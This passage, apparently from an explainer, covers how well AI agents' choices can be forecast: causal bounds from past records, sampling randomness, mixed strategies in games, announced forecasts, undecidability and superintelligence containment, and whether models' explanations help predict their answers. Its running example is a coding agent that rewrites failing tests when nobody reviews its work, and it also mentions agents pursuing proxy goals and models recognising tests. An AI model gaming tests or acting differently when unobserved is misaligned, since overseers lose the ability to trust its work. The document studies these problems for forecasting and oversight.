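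A hidden factor divides the patients into five equally common types. The table shows which patients each treatment cures under normal conditions, and which it would cure if *Z* were set to 1, according to two models the AI might have.

| Patient type | Usual *Z* | Usual result: tablet / injection | *Z* set to 1, Model A: tablet / injection | *Z* set to 1, Model B: tablet / injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
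| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share cured | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models give the results in the third column under normal conditions, so no amount of data from those conditions can distinguish them. With either model, the AI chose the injection, which cured 60% of patients against the tablet's 40%. Once the second drug sets everyone to *Z* = 1, an AI with Model A expects the injection to cure 80% and the tablet 20%, so it stays with the injection. An AI with Model B expects the injection to cure 40% and the tablet 80%, so it switches to the tablet.

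The naive forecast is that the AI will choose the injection again. In the record, the patients who already had *Z* = 1 were all of types 1 and 4. Among them, the injection cured everyone and the tablet only half, which seems to strengthen the forecast. But the drug also gives *Z* = 1 to types 2, 3 and 5, and nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment at that blood pressure. The two models are the same for types 1 and 4, for whom the drug changes nothing, but differ for the others.

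### When we can rule out a choice

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if we can rule out at least one of its possible decisions. We can rule out a decision if no model that fits the record makes it the best one. An agent is strongly predictable if we can rule out all its decisions but one. When there are only two options, as with the medical AI, the two definitions are equivalent. With more options, weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision we can rule out is the dangerous one.

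To rule out the tablet, we would have to show that the AI must expect the injection to do better. We know it believes that, among the 40% of patients who have *Z* = 1 anyway, the injection would cure everyone (0.4 of all patients) and the tablet would cure half (0.2). The other 60% could respond in any way. In the worst case for the injection, it cures none of them and the tablet cures them all, so the injection's lead is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. Model B is this case. In the worst case for the tablet, the reverse happens, and its lead is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Neither treatment is sure to be ahead, so we can't rule out either.

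Theorem 1 extends this calculation to agents that see some inputs, called the context, before they decide. Suppose an intervention sets some variables to fixed values. We can rule out decision 2 in a given context if and only if there is some decision 1 for which

*m*₁*q*₁ ÷ (*q*₁ + 1 − *p*₁) − (*m*₂*q*₂ + 1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*q*₂ + 1 − *p*₂) > 0

Here *p*₁ is the share of past cases under decision 1 in which the variables already had the values that the intervention will impose. The share that also had the context we are forecasting for is *q*₁, and *m*₁ is the average utility in those cases. The terms for decision 2 are defined the same way. In the remaining share, 1 − *p*, the variables had other values, so we can't tell from the record how the intervention would affect those cases. The formula assumes the worst case, in which they all have the context in question after the intervention and go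 as badly as possible under decision 1 and as well as possible under decision 2.

If the decision can't affect the context or the changed variables, *p* and *q* are the same for both decisions and the condition becomes much simpler:

*q* × (*m*₁ − *m*₂) > 1 − *p*

The left side measures how strongly the record favors decision 1, and the right side is the share of cases about which the record gives no information. The medical AI sees no inputs, so *q* = *p* = 0.4. The injection's success rate at *Z* = 1 was 0.5 higher than the tablet's, which makes the left side 0.2 and the right side 0.6. With the same success rates, we could rule out the tablet only if more than two thirds of the patients had *Z* = 1.

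The simpler formula shows why common situations are easier to forecast. Since *q* can't exceed *p* and the difference in utility can't exceed 1, the formula's condition can hold only if *p* is above one half. We can't rule out anything under a new condition that applied to half or fewer of the past cases, however good the agent's record is.

Suppose the company tells its coding agent that nobody will review its changes any more. In the past, 10% of jobs went unreviewed, and most of those were trivial. Even if the agent never rewrote a test in those jobs, it might still do so when nobody reviews the difficult ones.

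Whenever the condition fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct two models that both fit the record exactly but lead to opposite choices, so a better analysis of the same record wouldn't help.

### Vaguer changes and weaker assumptions

Setting a variable to a known value is an unusually clear kind of change. Often people know only that something about a variable will be different, such as how blood pressure behaves in patients at another hospital. If the AI knows only this, we can't use its past behavior to rule anything out, because we can't tell how it will interpret the change. The difference between the two treatments could be anything from −1 to 1.

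Knowing something about the new environment helps. In another version of the example, the AI trained mostly on young patients and will now treat older ones, 90% of whom have *Z* = 1, compared with 40% in training. The AI and the forecaster both know this figure but not its cause. For patients with *Z* = 1, the worst case for the injection is a lead of −0.55 instead of −1, while the tablet's is still −1. These limits may be too pessimistic, because the theorem for this kind of change doesn't always give the narrowest possible range.

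Observing the AI in several environments can also narrow the range, and never widens it. Suppose the new hospital fixes both blood pressure and diet. If the AI also trained in a trial that fixed everyone's blood pressure at the same level, we haven't seen its responses only for patients whose diet in the trial differed from the one the hospital sets.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions about the agent. If its probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (the largest error in the probability of any event), both worst cases become worse. The agent may also have learned to pursue a proxy, which usually goes along with the intended goal but isn't the same. In their example, at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the official measure are also healthy by the AI's own standard.

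| What the forecaster assumes | Injection's lead, at worst | Tablet's lead, at worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Z* set to 1, AI grounded | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| *Z* set to 1, AI's probabilities off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| *Z* set to 1, AI pursues a proxy for health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients, 90% with *Z* = 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| *Z* changes in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

If we know nothing about how the proxy relates to the intended goal, both worst cases fall to −1 and the record is useless. This is a serious problem for AI systems, whose learned goals may differ from the intended ones. Levine notes that we can't infer both the goal and the beliefs from behavior alone, because many combinations of the two would produce the same choices.

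An agent may also choose imperfectly and not distinguish between options that are nearly as good as each other. We then have to show that another decision is better by more than some margin, which makes a decision harder to rule out.

### Where real agents differ from the theory

The least realistic assumption is that the forecaster has unlimited data. She needs to know what happens after every decision in every circumstance, including decisions the agent would normally avoid. An agent that experiments during training may leave such a record. But if the medical AI had always given the injection, we would know nothing about the tablet. With little data, even the shares and success rates in the formula are uncertain. Bellot and colleagues also warn that their limits may be unreliable where there is feedback, as when a coding agent runs a test, reads the error and tries again.

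The theory may also make some real systems look less predictable than they are, because it assumes that the agent knows about the change and reconsiders its choice. A language model's output probabilities depend only on its input. If its input is the same after the change, its past answers to that input are still a good guide, apart from randomness. The medical AI's choice is open only because it knows about the second drug. A change in the mix of users' requests can still make a forecast less accurate, but we have to measure by how much.

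Some agents follow fixed rules. Bellot and colleagues mention that developers might train a system never to take actions that count as harmful, whatever the expected utility. If the training worked, we could rule out those actions without knowing the agent's beliefs, though we would still have to forecast how it would apply the rule to unfamiliar cases.

### Beliefs about harm and fairness

We might also want to know whether an agent believes its decisions are harmful or unfair. Bellot and colleagues define both by comparison with something that didn't happen. A decision is fair to a person if the agent expects the same utility for her as it would if she had belonged to another group, such as the other sex. It harms her if she would have been better off under a different decision.

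We cannot tell from any record of behavior whether an agent considers its decisions fair in this sense. Suppose a treatment works for 70% of women with a certain condition. A grounded agent knows this figure, but it could hold any belief about how well the treatment would have worked if those same women had been men, so the difference it expects could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so we can never prove that the agent considers the decision unfair, or even that it considers it roughly fair. Behavior does put some limits on what the agent could believe about direct discrimination, a different measure that compares the groups while holding all other variables fixed.

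The paper's introduction makes the same claim about perceived harm, but its own theorem is less pessimistic. We can't find the exact amount of harm the agent believes it causes, but we can limit it. For the medical AI under normal conditions, the injection harms a patient if it fails and the tablet would have worked. The injection fails for 40% of patients and the tablet works for 40%. These could be the same people or entirely different ones, so the share harmed is between 0 and 40%. (The formula printed in the theorem can't be right, because it gives the maximum harm when both treatments always work.)

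### Evidence that narrows the range

The models give different predictions for the medical AI's new patients because something hidden affects both the patients' blood pressure and their response to treatment. If we knew there were no such common cause, we could assume that patients whose *Z* the drug sets to 1 would respond like those who already had *Z* = 1. The injection would then cure everyone and the tablet would cure half, so an AI that also knew this would choose the injection. Bellot and colleagues show that partial knowledge of this kind also narrows the range.

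A researcher can learn more by changing the environment and watching how the agent responds. Suppose she tells the medical AI that a share *α* of patients, chosen at random, will take the second drug, and then raises *α* step by step. With Model A, the AI chooses the injection throughout. With Model B, it expects the injection to cure 0.4*α* + 0.6(1 − *α*) of the patients and the tablet to cure 0.8*α* + 0.4(1 − *α*). These are equal at *α* = 1/3, so the AI switches to the tablet above that share. From the switching point, the researcher can also work out that the AI expects the tablet to lead by 0.4 when everyone takes the second drug.

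Levine describes an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that generalizes this method. If an agent chooses nearly optimally under a large enough set of changes, and we know its utility, its choices reveal an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The theorem requires many experiments rather than a record from one environment, so it doesn't contradict the later paper. It also assumes that the agent knows about each change, that its decision doesn't alter the variables its utility depends on, and that the researcher can learn its exact choice probabilities. Levine says it is an open problem how many experiments she would need if she saw only individual choices instead of their probabilities. A model recovered from safe experiments could help her predict behavior in situations she can't stage.

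More capable agents may be easier to study this way. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide range of goals with many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that we can extract this model from its behavior. Levine explains that when each goal combines a sequence of *n* smaller goals, the error in each extracted probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving the error takes four times as many smaller goals.

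*World Models in Pieces* (2026) warns that if an agent isn't competent at all the goals we use to test it, one can construct a false model of the environment that makes its behavior look sensible. The main difficulty often lies in rare events, which are often the ones we most want to forecast, and in states that the agent must pass through to reach its goal. We therefore need separate evidence that the agent is competent before we trust a model extracted from its choices.

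Looking inside the system could also help. Two networks can do equally well in training and behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, so to predict their behavior on those inputs we need to know which algorithm each one learned. Levine describes small neural networks that learned the multiplication table of a finite group, a mathematical structure in which every product has one correct answer. Networks trained from different random starting points built their algorithms from different mathematical components.

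We could also ask the agent what it would do. Bellot and colleagues leave this evidence out of their theory and doubt that an agent's answers will reliably match its actions. Blandfort and Pawar's tests support this doubt, because the behavior of other models was a better guide than the agent's own answers. The theory leaves out evidence from other models too.

### Probabilities without a guarantee

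Bellot and colleagues study what can be proved, so they count any model that fits the record as possible, even a far-fetched one. A forecaster can assign probabilities instead. In the medical AI example, she doesn't know what share of the other 60% of patients the AI expects each treatment to cure. The AI will switch from the injection to the tablet only if it expects the tablet's share to be more than 33⅓ percentage points higher. If she considers every combination of the two shares equally likely, the probability that the AI stays with the injection is 7/9, or about 78%.

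Her log loss will be 0.25 if the AI chooses the injection and 1.50 if it chooses the tablet, compared with 0.69 either way for someone who gives even odds. Whether her forecast is better than even odds depends on what she assumed about the patients nobody has observed, and she can't check that assumption with data from the old environment.

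## Limits set by randomness, computation and reactions to the forecast

Even if the company knew its coding agent's exact goals and beliefs, it might not be able to predict the agent's next action. A language model's output is partly random, so the same bug report can lead the agent to search the code in one run and check the error log in the next.

### The ceiling on a forecast

Suppose the agent starts each job by searching the code, reading the error log or running the tests. On any given job, it takes its most likely first action 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. A forecaster who knows these probabilities does best by always naming the most likely action, which makes her right 60% of the time. Studying the agent further can't improve her accuracy unless it gives her access to the random draw. If she instead named each action as often as the agent takes it, she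 would be right only 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44% of the time.

The agent's most likely action depends on the report. Suppose that action is searching the code for five of every eight reports and reading the log for the other three. The agent takes its most likely action 60% of the time, and it searches the code 20% of the time when reading the log is most likely. A naive baseline that always predicts "search" is then right 0.625 × 60% + 0.375 × 20% = 45% of the time. Knowing the agent's exact probabilities raises accuracy to at most 60%, a gain of 15 percentage points. The baseline is wrong 55% of the time, so the highest possible skill is 15/55, or about 27%.

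Log loss has a matching floor, called the entropy of the agent's choice:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of action *i*. For probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, the entropy is 0.95, and no forecast can have a lower expected log loss. A naive forecaster who gives the agent's overall frequencies (45% search, 35% log, 20% tests) on every report scores 1.05, so the highest possible skill under log loss is about 9%.

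| Forecast | Share correct | Expected log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall frequencies on every report | 45% | 1.05 |
| True probabilities for each report | 60% | 0.95 |
| Likeliest action for each report at 90%, the others at 5% | 60% | 1.26 |

The overconfident forecaster in the last row always knows which action is likeliest, but her log loss is still worse than the naive one's.

### Temperature and long runs

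A setting called temperature controls much of this randomness by changing the probabilities from which a language model draws its next token. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agent chose its first action with a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the most likely action's probability from 60% to 82%, and raising the temperature to 2 would lower that probability to 46%. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely token.

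In practice, even temperature 0 leaves some randomness. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen model, asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A forecast of the birthplace wording could be right 99.2% of the time, but the most common full response appeared only 78 times, so a forecast of the full response could be right at most 7.8% of the time.

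The differences came from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. After Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, a batch of requests took 42 seconds with the fixed order instead of 26.

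Small differences matter more for agents, because each action affects what the agent sees next. If we predict each action correctly 99% of the time, we will predict 100 in a row correctly only 37% of the time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) recorded 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software problems. Repeated runs on the same problem usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one pair at temperature 0, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens before one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

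Bjarnason and colleagues also measured how often the final result changed between attempts at the same problem. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but 15.5% every time, so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 37.4% of the problems. For those problems, nobody could have forecast the result of each attempt with certainty from the problem and the agent alone.

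Rates are much easier to forecast than single results because the randomness averages out. The share of all 500 problems solved varied by only 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten runs of the same agent. If the company's agent rewrites tests in 10% of jobs, independently each time, chance will typically move the rate over 10,000 jobs by only 0.3 points. Newer agents may also vary less. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of building web applications, Claude Fable 5's overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 across three runs, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8. The overall grade is an average over many tasks, so its variation doesn't measure how predictable Fable 5 was on each one.

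### Matching pennies

Some agents benefit from being unpredictable. In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who favored heads would lose to an opponent who noticed. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, each picks heads at random half the time. However much we know about such a player, we can't predict her next move with better than 50% accuracy, and the lowest possible expected log loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

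Unequal prizes can raise the highest accuracy a forecast can reach. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) used a version of the game in which one player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row's prizes, in units of a base prize, are *k* for Top and Left, 2 for Bottom and Right, and 1 otherwise. If Column chooses Left with probability *L*, Row expects *kL* + (1 − *L*) from Top and *L* + 2(1 − *L*) from Bottom. These are equal when *L* = 1/*k*, which is Column's equilibrium strategy. Column's prizes don't depend on *k*, so Row should choose Top half the time for any *k*. At *k* = 8, we can forecast Column's move correctly 87.5% of the time by always saying "Right", but we can forecast Row's move correctly only 50% of the time.

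The six language models Foster tested were far more predictable than this. When they played Row at *k* = 8 and reasoned before answering, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of games. In many of the answers Foster read, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then settled on one action anyway. One answer included the explanation "But since I have to pick one".

When *k* was 2, Top and Bottom were equally attractive, and the models playing Row almost always chose whichever action came first in the prompt. Because Foster had varied the order, they chose each action about half the time, which looked like equilibrium play. Gemma 4 chose the first action in all 1,440 games. A forecaster who knew only its totals would have been right half the time, while one who knew about the order could have predicted every one of its moves. The limit on forecast accuracy therefore depends on how much a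 system's choice varies when the input stays the same, which we can't infer from how often it takes each action overall.

The models were no better at following stated probabilities. When Foster told them to choose between two letters with given probabilities, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always picked the more likely letter unless the odds were even. In another test, the models had to make ten choices in a row at even odds and could see their earlier choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, so anyone who had seen nine choices could name the tenth.

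With a random-number tool, all six models came close to the stated probabilities, but in the game some of them often didn't use it. An opponent who had studied their past choices could still earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the models. Against Haiku and GPT-6 Luna, which used the tool in most games, Foster found no statistically clear gain. An agent that uses random numbers can therefore make itself about as unpredictable as it chooses.

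### Agents that react to the forecast

The philosopher Michael Scriven thought that people could make a forecast wrong without relying on chance. His example, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), is an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver realizes that the agent expects another accident, takes more care and proves the agent wrong.

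The agent could avoid this by keeping his forecast secret, but Scriven argued that secrecy isn't always enough. Suppose a woman wants above all to prove a forecaster wrong. She knows everything he knows about her and has time to work out what he will conclude. If the evidence implies she will turn left, she can see this too and will turn right. The evidence therefore didn't imply she would turn left, and the same reasoning applies to turning right. Reversing the forecast doesn't help, because she can work out the reversal too. Scriven concluded that nobody can make a correct forecast from this evidence, even in secret, and added that it would be simple to program a computer to behave the same way.

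Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied in 1966 that this argument tacitly assumes that both the forecaster and the woman can finish their calculations. They saw no reason to believe this. To predict her, he has to work through her reasoning, which includes her attempt to work through his, so the more calculation either can do, the more the other needs. If only the forecaster finishes, she can't work out his forecast and it comes true. If he can't finish, he can only guess. A person who can do enough calculation could escape any given forecaster, but another forecaster who can do more could still predict her.

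A forecast can fail because it is announced while its subject can still react. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, point out that a simple machine that outputs 1 when told "0" and 0 when told "1" will defeat any forecast announced to it, however fast the forecaster calculates. An outside observer who knows that the forecaster will announce 0 can predict that the machine will output 1, as long as she doesn't tell the machine.

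Announced forecasts of rates can still come true if they allow for the reaction. Suppose the agent would rewrite tests in 12% of jobs if nobody made a forecast. When the company publishes a forecast, its engineers write clearer instructions, which lower the real rate by half a point for each percentage point in the forecast. If the company publishes 12%, the rate falls to 6% and the forecast is wrong. If it publishes 8%, the rate falls to 12 − 0.5 × 8 = 8%, as forecast. Allowing for the reaction isn't always possible. Scriven describes an election in which some voters abandon a candidate once the published forecast shows him winning. The forecast can then be wrong whichever winner it names.

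Withholding a forecast keeps it from affecting the target system's behavior if the system can't work it out and nobody acts on it in a way that changes the system's situation. Both conditions usually hold when researchers write down a forecast about a language model, keep it out of the model's input and training data, and then run their test. Secrecy helps less if the model can recognize that it is being tested and guess what the testers expect. It also doesn't help if engineers change the model's instructions because of the forecast. A system that isn't disposed to defy forecasts may behave the same way whether or not it sees them.

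### What undecidability rules out

Computer science has results that sound like stronger limits on prediction. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to any question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

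Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) applied the halting problem to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. If a checker could tell whether any given program would harm people, we could use it to find out whether any harmless program eventually stops. We would write a new program that runs the harmless one to the end and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if the first one stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence that can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input.

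The proof shows that every checker fails on some programs, but those may not include the program we care about. It also doesn't apply to questions with a time limit, such as whether the coding agent will delete the customer database within its first 500 commands. If we have the agent's inputs and random draws, we can answer that by running it for 500 commands. The proof concerns guaranteed yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't prevent anyone from giving good probabilities. Alfonseca and colleagues note that we trust the programs on our phones for practical purposes without proof of safety, though they doubt that we can extend this trust to a superintelligence.

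Much progress is possible on particular programs, including one of their own examples of the difficulty. These are the "busy beavers", the tiny programs that write the most symbols before stopping. About 40 programs with five internal states appeared to run forever, but nobody had proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled whether each of the 181,385,789 five-state programs it needed to consider stops, with a computer-checked proof. No single method can handle every program, so the proof used several, each suited to certain types, and thirteen programs needed individual proofs. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as returning "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown".

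One of those thirteen starts repeating itself only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, far more than any computer could simulate, but the researchers proved that it never stops. For most of the other programs that run forever, they found a set of situations that the program can never leave and in which it never stops. The company can reason about its agent in a similar way. If the agent has no way to write to the customer database, the company knows, without predicting any of the agent's commands, that it won't delete the database. Programs with six states are much harder, and some were still unsolved when the paper appeared.

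### Running a copy

The most direct way to forecast what a system will do is to run a copy of it first. This requires no theory of its goals or beliefs, and it works even if the system is far more capable than the forecaster.

A single run can be a poor forecast, though. In the example with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, two runs on the same report start with the same action only 44% of the time. This figure, the agent's rerun consistency, is slightly worse here than the accuracy of always predicting "search". The forecaster can get close to the 60% ceiling by running the copy many times on the report and predicting the most common action. She can exceed the ceiling only by reproducing the random draw. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that makes this possible. The user supplies a number called a seed, and the same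 seed and input produce the same output even above temperature 0. The software slows the model by about 34% on average.

Running the copy many times can be expensive. To estimate a rate of about 10% with a standard error of one percentage point, the company would need 900 runs. The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues studied used about 426,000 tokens per run, so 900 runs would use roughly 384 million tokens. The company also has to keep the copy from doing any damage, for example by giving it a fake database, and this changes what the copy sees.

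We can't forecast a system's behavior by running a copy if we can't reproduce the real inputs. Some of these inputs are technical. On an ordinary server, the output can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can also change a model's responses. The company could control these technical factors at some expense, but it can't get next month's bug reports in advance.

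Replaying old jobs only partly solves this. Suppose the agent asked the customer last month which gift card she had used, and she answered. If the copy instead asks which browser she used, the record contains no answer. The company has to invent one, perhaps by having another language model play the customer, and after that the forecast of the agent also depends on a forecast of the customer.

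## Experiments on whether explanations help predict a model's answers

The company can't run a copy of its agent on bug reports that nobody has written yet, but it can ask the agent why it handled the old ones as it did. If the agent explains that it left a failing test unchanged because the report mentioned customers losing money, we might expect it to be equally careful with the next report about money. Researchers have tested whether such explanations improve forecasts, mostly with language models that answer short questions.

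These experiments measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's answer to a changed version of a question, often after reading the model's explanation of its original answer. An explanation does well on this measure if it helps the observer predict, even if it doesn't correctly describe the model's inner workings.

### How the experiments work

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether various employees were likely to leave their company soon. One employee was a married woman aged 31 to 40 with a bachelor's degree and an entry-level sales job. She earned less than $3,000 a month and had been at the company for two years or less. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Sonnet 4.5 cited the low pay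 and junior position for someone of her age and education.

The changed question gave her a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. Five other language models forecast these two answers. All five were right about each model after reading that model's own explanation and wrong after reading the other model's.

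In the standard design, a person or a model makes two forecasts of how the target model will answer a changed version of a question. The first forecast, the baseline, is made after seeing the original question, the target model's answer to it and the changed question. The second is made after also seeing the target model's explanation. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two forecasts, and the skill is the gain divided by the baseline's error rate. Mayne and colleagues call this skill "normalized simulatability gain". For example, if predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the skill is 9/30, or 30%.

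*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which formalized counterfactual simulatability for language models, measured prediction accuracy only with explanations, so its results don't show whether a normal explanation is better than none. It did check that the test could detect bad explanations. When the researchers forced a model to argue for the answer it had not chosen, predictions based on its explanations were right 45.2 percentage points less often than with normal explanations.

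### Gains on yes-or-no questions

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 target models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving, income and bank marketing. For these six, the changed question described another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. The seventh contained dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. Averaged over the five predictors, accuracy was 64% to 75% without explanations and 70% to 82% with them. Explanations improved the forecasts for all 18 models, with a skill of 11% to 37%.

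People gained much less from explanations in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026). The experiment used general-knowledge questions, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and changed them in seven ways, such as replacing a word with a related one, turning "all" into "some", or adding a fact. Twenty-eight student volunteers forecast GPT-4's answers to changed versions of 50 questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a skill of about 5%. If we treat the roughly 700 forecasts in each round as independent, the standard error of the gain is about 2.6 percentage points, so chance could easily explain it.

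The students beat a naive forecast even without the explanations. Across the full set of questions, a forecaster who always predicted "same answer as before" would have been right about 54% of the time. Relative to that baseline, the students had a skill of roughly 16% without explanations and 20% with them, so most of their skill came from comparing the two questions.

Hong and Roth also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 act as predictors and reported much larger gains, averaging about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. However, these models could decline to guess, and the scoring counted that as a wrong answer. When GPT-4.1 read GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, it attempted 81% of the questions instead of 64%, but its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 84% to 86%. Had it tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from 72% to 79%, so about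 half of the reported gain came from guessing more often. (A few rows of the published results can't be right, because the predictor gets more questions right than it attempted. These rows may distort the two averages, but they don't affect the figures for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations.)

| Target model | Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Skill (95% interval) | Source |
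| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 28 students | 61.4% | 63.4% | 5% | Hong and Roth |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4.1, with coin tosses | 72.0% | 79.3% | 26% | Hong and Roth |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | five models | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% (9–13%) | Mayne and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | five models | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% (26–31%) | Mayne and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | five models | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% (32–37%) | Mayne and colleagues |
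| Gemma 3 4B | five models | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% (34–39%) | Mayne and colleagues |

People may not gain as much from explanations as the model predictors did. The students and a model predictor gave the same forecast on only about 60% of the questions they both answered, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Even the best predictors stayed well below the highest possible accuracy. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B many times on each changed question to find each model's most common answer. A forecaster who always predicted that answer would have been right about 94% of the time for Qwen and 97% for Gemma. With explanations, the predictors reached about 81% for both models, up from 71%, less than half of the possible improvement.

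### Phrases, summaries and medical advice

Predicting a phrase is harder than predicting yes or no. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-5 mini had to predict the exact answers of the target models, which were small versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. For some questions, the right answer was that the passage didn't contain one.

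This experiment compared two kinds of explanation, feature attributions and rationales. For a feature attribution, software measures how much each part of the passage influenced the answer and reports the most influential sentence or word. A rationale is text the target model writes itself, either as steps before its answer or as a justification afterwards. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct forecasts.

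| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

The steps written by Llama corrected 332 forecasts and made 43 correct ones wrong. These counts imply a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points on the 24.0-point gain in accuracy. The paper doesn't report the baseline accuracy, so we can't calculate the skill exactly, but it must be at least 24% because the baseline's error rate can't exceed 100%.

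These gains may be weaker evidence about the target models than they seem. The paper describes the predictor as seeing the passage, but the prompt it prints contains only the two questions, the target's first answer and the explanation. If GPT-5 mini never saw the passage, an explanation that quoted from it could help just by supplying missing facts. Even a randomly chosen sentence from the passage raised accuracy for Llama by about 4.5 points.

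A second experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. Hong and Roth trained a small model to imitate each target's answers, with or without the target's explanations as extra training data. When tested, it saw the passage but no explanation. Training on the influential sentences now made almost no difference (between −1.0 and +0.2 points). Training on the step-by-step rationales still helped, by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. Those rationales therefore probably contained some information about how the targets answer.

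In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into separate points and checked how many appeared in the model's next output, because nobody can predict a whole summary word for word. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo's explanation was that a news summary should include the key event and any direct quotes, the annotators looked for both in its summary of another article. They did the same for answers to medical questions from a Taiwanese health website, where an explanation might link a blocked nose to a visit to an allergist.

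For each task and each style of explanation, student annotators judged up to 45 pairs of an explanation and a new input. In news summaries, 81% of the points appeared when GPT-4 Turbo wrote its explanation before the summary, and 89% when it wrote the explanation afterwards. The figures for medical advice were 51% and 59%. GPT-4 Turbo scored a larger test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, in which the shares ranged from 66% to 93% for news and from 46% to 66% for medical advice.

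Since there was no round without explanations, these figures don't show that explanations improved readers' predictions or that readers beat a naive prediction. A reader could guess that a news summary will mention the key event without any explanation from the model. The study also prompted the models to explain their summaries in general terms, and general points are easier for a summary to satisfy. Medical advice is harder to predict because a small detail can change it. In an example from Limpijankit and colleagues, a user has chest pain during exercise. The model's advice might be to warm up for longer, but it might change to stopping a high-caffeine supplement if the user adds that he recently started taking one.

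### A model's own explanation and another model's

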